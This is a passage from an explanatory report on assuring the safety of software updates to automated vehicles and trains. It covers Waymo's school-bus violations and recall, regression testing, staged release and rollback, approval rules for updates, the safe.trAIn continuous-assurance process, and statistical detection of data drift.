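| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | In Atlanta, a Waymo car stops beside a school bus, then drives around it while children are getting off |
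| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after seeing a media report |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a software fix on its fleet |
| 20 November 2025 | The Austin district reports 19 violations since August, at least five of them after Waymo said it had begun updating its software |
| December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles; the district reports a further violation |
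| January 2026 | More violations follow in Austin, and the NTSB opens its own investigation |

According to Waymo's recall report, a car could slow or stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus was still displaying its signals. The car could therefore fail to keep waiting even after it had detected the bus.

The NTSB's preliminary findings on one of the January cases point to a second cause. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Preliminary reports do not state a probable cause, so this one does not establish how much the software, the car's question or the assistant's training contributed.

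Scenario testing before release should have caught the original fault. Stopped school buses are common, the law is clear, and engineers can stage these encounters on a closed track with different buses, approach angles and waiting times. The tests should also have included wrong answers from remote assistants, since a car that can detect a stop sign should not pass it because of one mistaken reply.

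The violations recurred because the fix had not been validated. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. At that rate, the chance of two weeks without a violation was only about 5%. The district's bus cameras could therefore have shown within a few school weeks whether the fix had reduced the violations, though not whether it had eliminated them.

The case also shows the limits of crash reporting. NHTSA's order did not require companies to report these violations, because they were not crashes, and the evidence came largely from a bystander's video and the school district. The UN rules should cover such violations better, because they require automated cars to obey traffic law and treat a failure to meet the rules' requirements as a reportable occurrence.

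### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

When engineers correct a line of conventional software, they can trace which functions the change affects, but retraining a neural network can change its response to nearly every image. A network retrained only on new examples can lose much of what it learned from the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples into the training reduces this effect but does not guarantee that the network keeps every old ability.

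Suppose the developers try to improve the earlier detector that just met its target but was much worse at finding people lying down, who make up 1% of those on the track. They retrain it with more images of such people:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Misses of people lying down | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Misses of upright people | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Overall | 0.995 in 10,000 | 1.29 in 10,000 |

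The update reduces the known weakness tenfold but makes the train less safe. A quick check on 2,000 upright people would probably not reveal this, because the new version would have about a 78% chance of detecting all of them.

How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what it describes. The hazard analysis, the measured braking distances and the count of obstacles on the line usually remain valid, but the old detector's record of encounters without a miss does not automatically apply to the new one. If the railway kept the recordings, it can run the new version on them, but only recordings that the developers did not use for retraining provide independent evidence. For a car, replaying recordings also has the limits of shadow mode.

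### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

Regression testing checks that a new version can still do what the old one could. Developers rerun earlier tests, including every past incident, and add new examples. They then compare the two versions case by case and group by group.

In a staged release, the company installs the update on a few vehicles first. This works well for detecting frequent problems. Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, so a release to 5% of it would cover about 195,000 miles in a week. If cars normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, a 50% increase would be obvious. Injury crashes are much rarer. At Waymo's recent rate, the company would expect 0.1 injury crashes in those miles, and even if the update tripled the rate, there would be a 73% chance of seeing none.

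Rollback means returning to the previous version. Companies have to keep that version available and compatible with the vehicle's other software, and they have to stop or restrict the fleet if a fault is too dangerous to leave in place during the change. Rolling back a safety fix also restores the fault it corrected. If a new version solves the school-bus problem but brakes badly in rain, keeping it and excluding rain from the ODD may be safer than running either version without limits.

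### When an update needs a new approval

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, they must return to the approval authority before releasing the update. Under US self-certification, Waymo could install its school-bus fix before filing the recall, and nobody outside the company had to check beforehand that the fix worked.

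There is no agreed rule on how large a change to a trained model should trigger a new approval. The group that drafted Regulation 185 left system updates and their thresholds for later work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and change control, so that the manufacturer would not need a new approval for each model update. GlobalAutoRegs describes the proposal as an addition to existing management systems.

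Requiring a full approval for every update could delay urgent fixes by months. But a manufacturer can follow a good process and still release a detector that can no longer do something the previous version could. A sensible compromise would be to agree in advance on the permitted kinds of change and the tests each new version must pass. Anything beyond them, such as a wider operational design domain (ODD), would need a new approval.

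### The safe.trAIn proposal for continuous assurance

Railways have traditionally updated safety-critical software only every few months or years, because reassessment is slow. In *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, a 2023 paper from the safe.trAIn project, Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues expect trained components to need updates more often because of problems that appear in operation, changes in the railway's surroundings, and new legal requirements such as additional tests.

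Their process adds a safety assessment to MLOps, the common practice of linking the development of a trained model with its operation. An update would go through these steps:

1. Developers check the new data, retrain the model and test it by itself.
2. They combine it with the conventional software and test the result in simulation.
3. They repeat the tests with the train's actual computer and sensors.
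4. The new version runs in shadow mode on a train.
5. After that, it controls the train in field tests.
6. Independent assessors review the updated safety case.
7. The train enters service, where monitoring collects unfamiliar situations for the next version.

The results of each test would go into a structured safety case, so that assessors could see which claims had new evidence. The developers would also store the training data, model parameters and test results for every version, which would make it much easier to find out why a system lost an ability after an update.

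The proposal speeds up the collection of evidence more than its assessment. Zeller and colleagues leave open how assessors could reuse earlier results after a change, how to adapt the safety case automatically when the ODD or data change, and which measurements would reveal unsafe behaviour in service. They also doubt that safety analysis can be fully automated without experts. If assessors need three months for each version, monthly updates will not be possible, even if the automated tests take only a week. Step 7 depends on detecting data drift, but the project's later example safety case did not show that drift was under control.

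### Detecting data drift

Engineers detect drift in sensor data by comparing recent inputs with a reference set from development. They may track simple properties such as brightness, or values from inside the neural network, and raise an alert when the difference passes a threshold.

Large amounts of data make such tests too sensitive. Suppose 30% of the train's reference images are dark, compared with 30.5% of 100,000 recent images. A chi-square test gives 11.9, far above the usual limit of 3.84, although the change is trivial. Engineers therefore need a threshold for how large a change matters, as well as a test of whether it is real. They also have to compare recent images with reference images from the same season, because otherwise the normal change each autumn will look like drift.

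A dangerous change can be hard to detect when the events it affects are rare. A fleet of 100 trains that meets 365 obstacles a year, all of them people, would meet between three and four people lying down in an average year. If the proportion lying down doubled, the fleet would meet about seven, but it would also meet seven or more by chance in about 8% of years without any change. The railway could therefore run for a year at a much higher risk with only weak evidence of it.

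Drift and errors have to be measured separately. A detector may work well on images from a new camera even though their statistics have changed, or fail on workers in a new jacket that hardly changes the overall statistics. To measure errors, people have to label a sample of recent images, including some in which the detector reported nothing. The sample has to be very large to measure rare misses.
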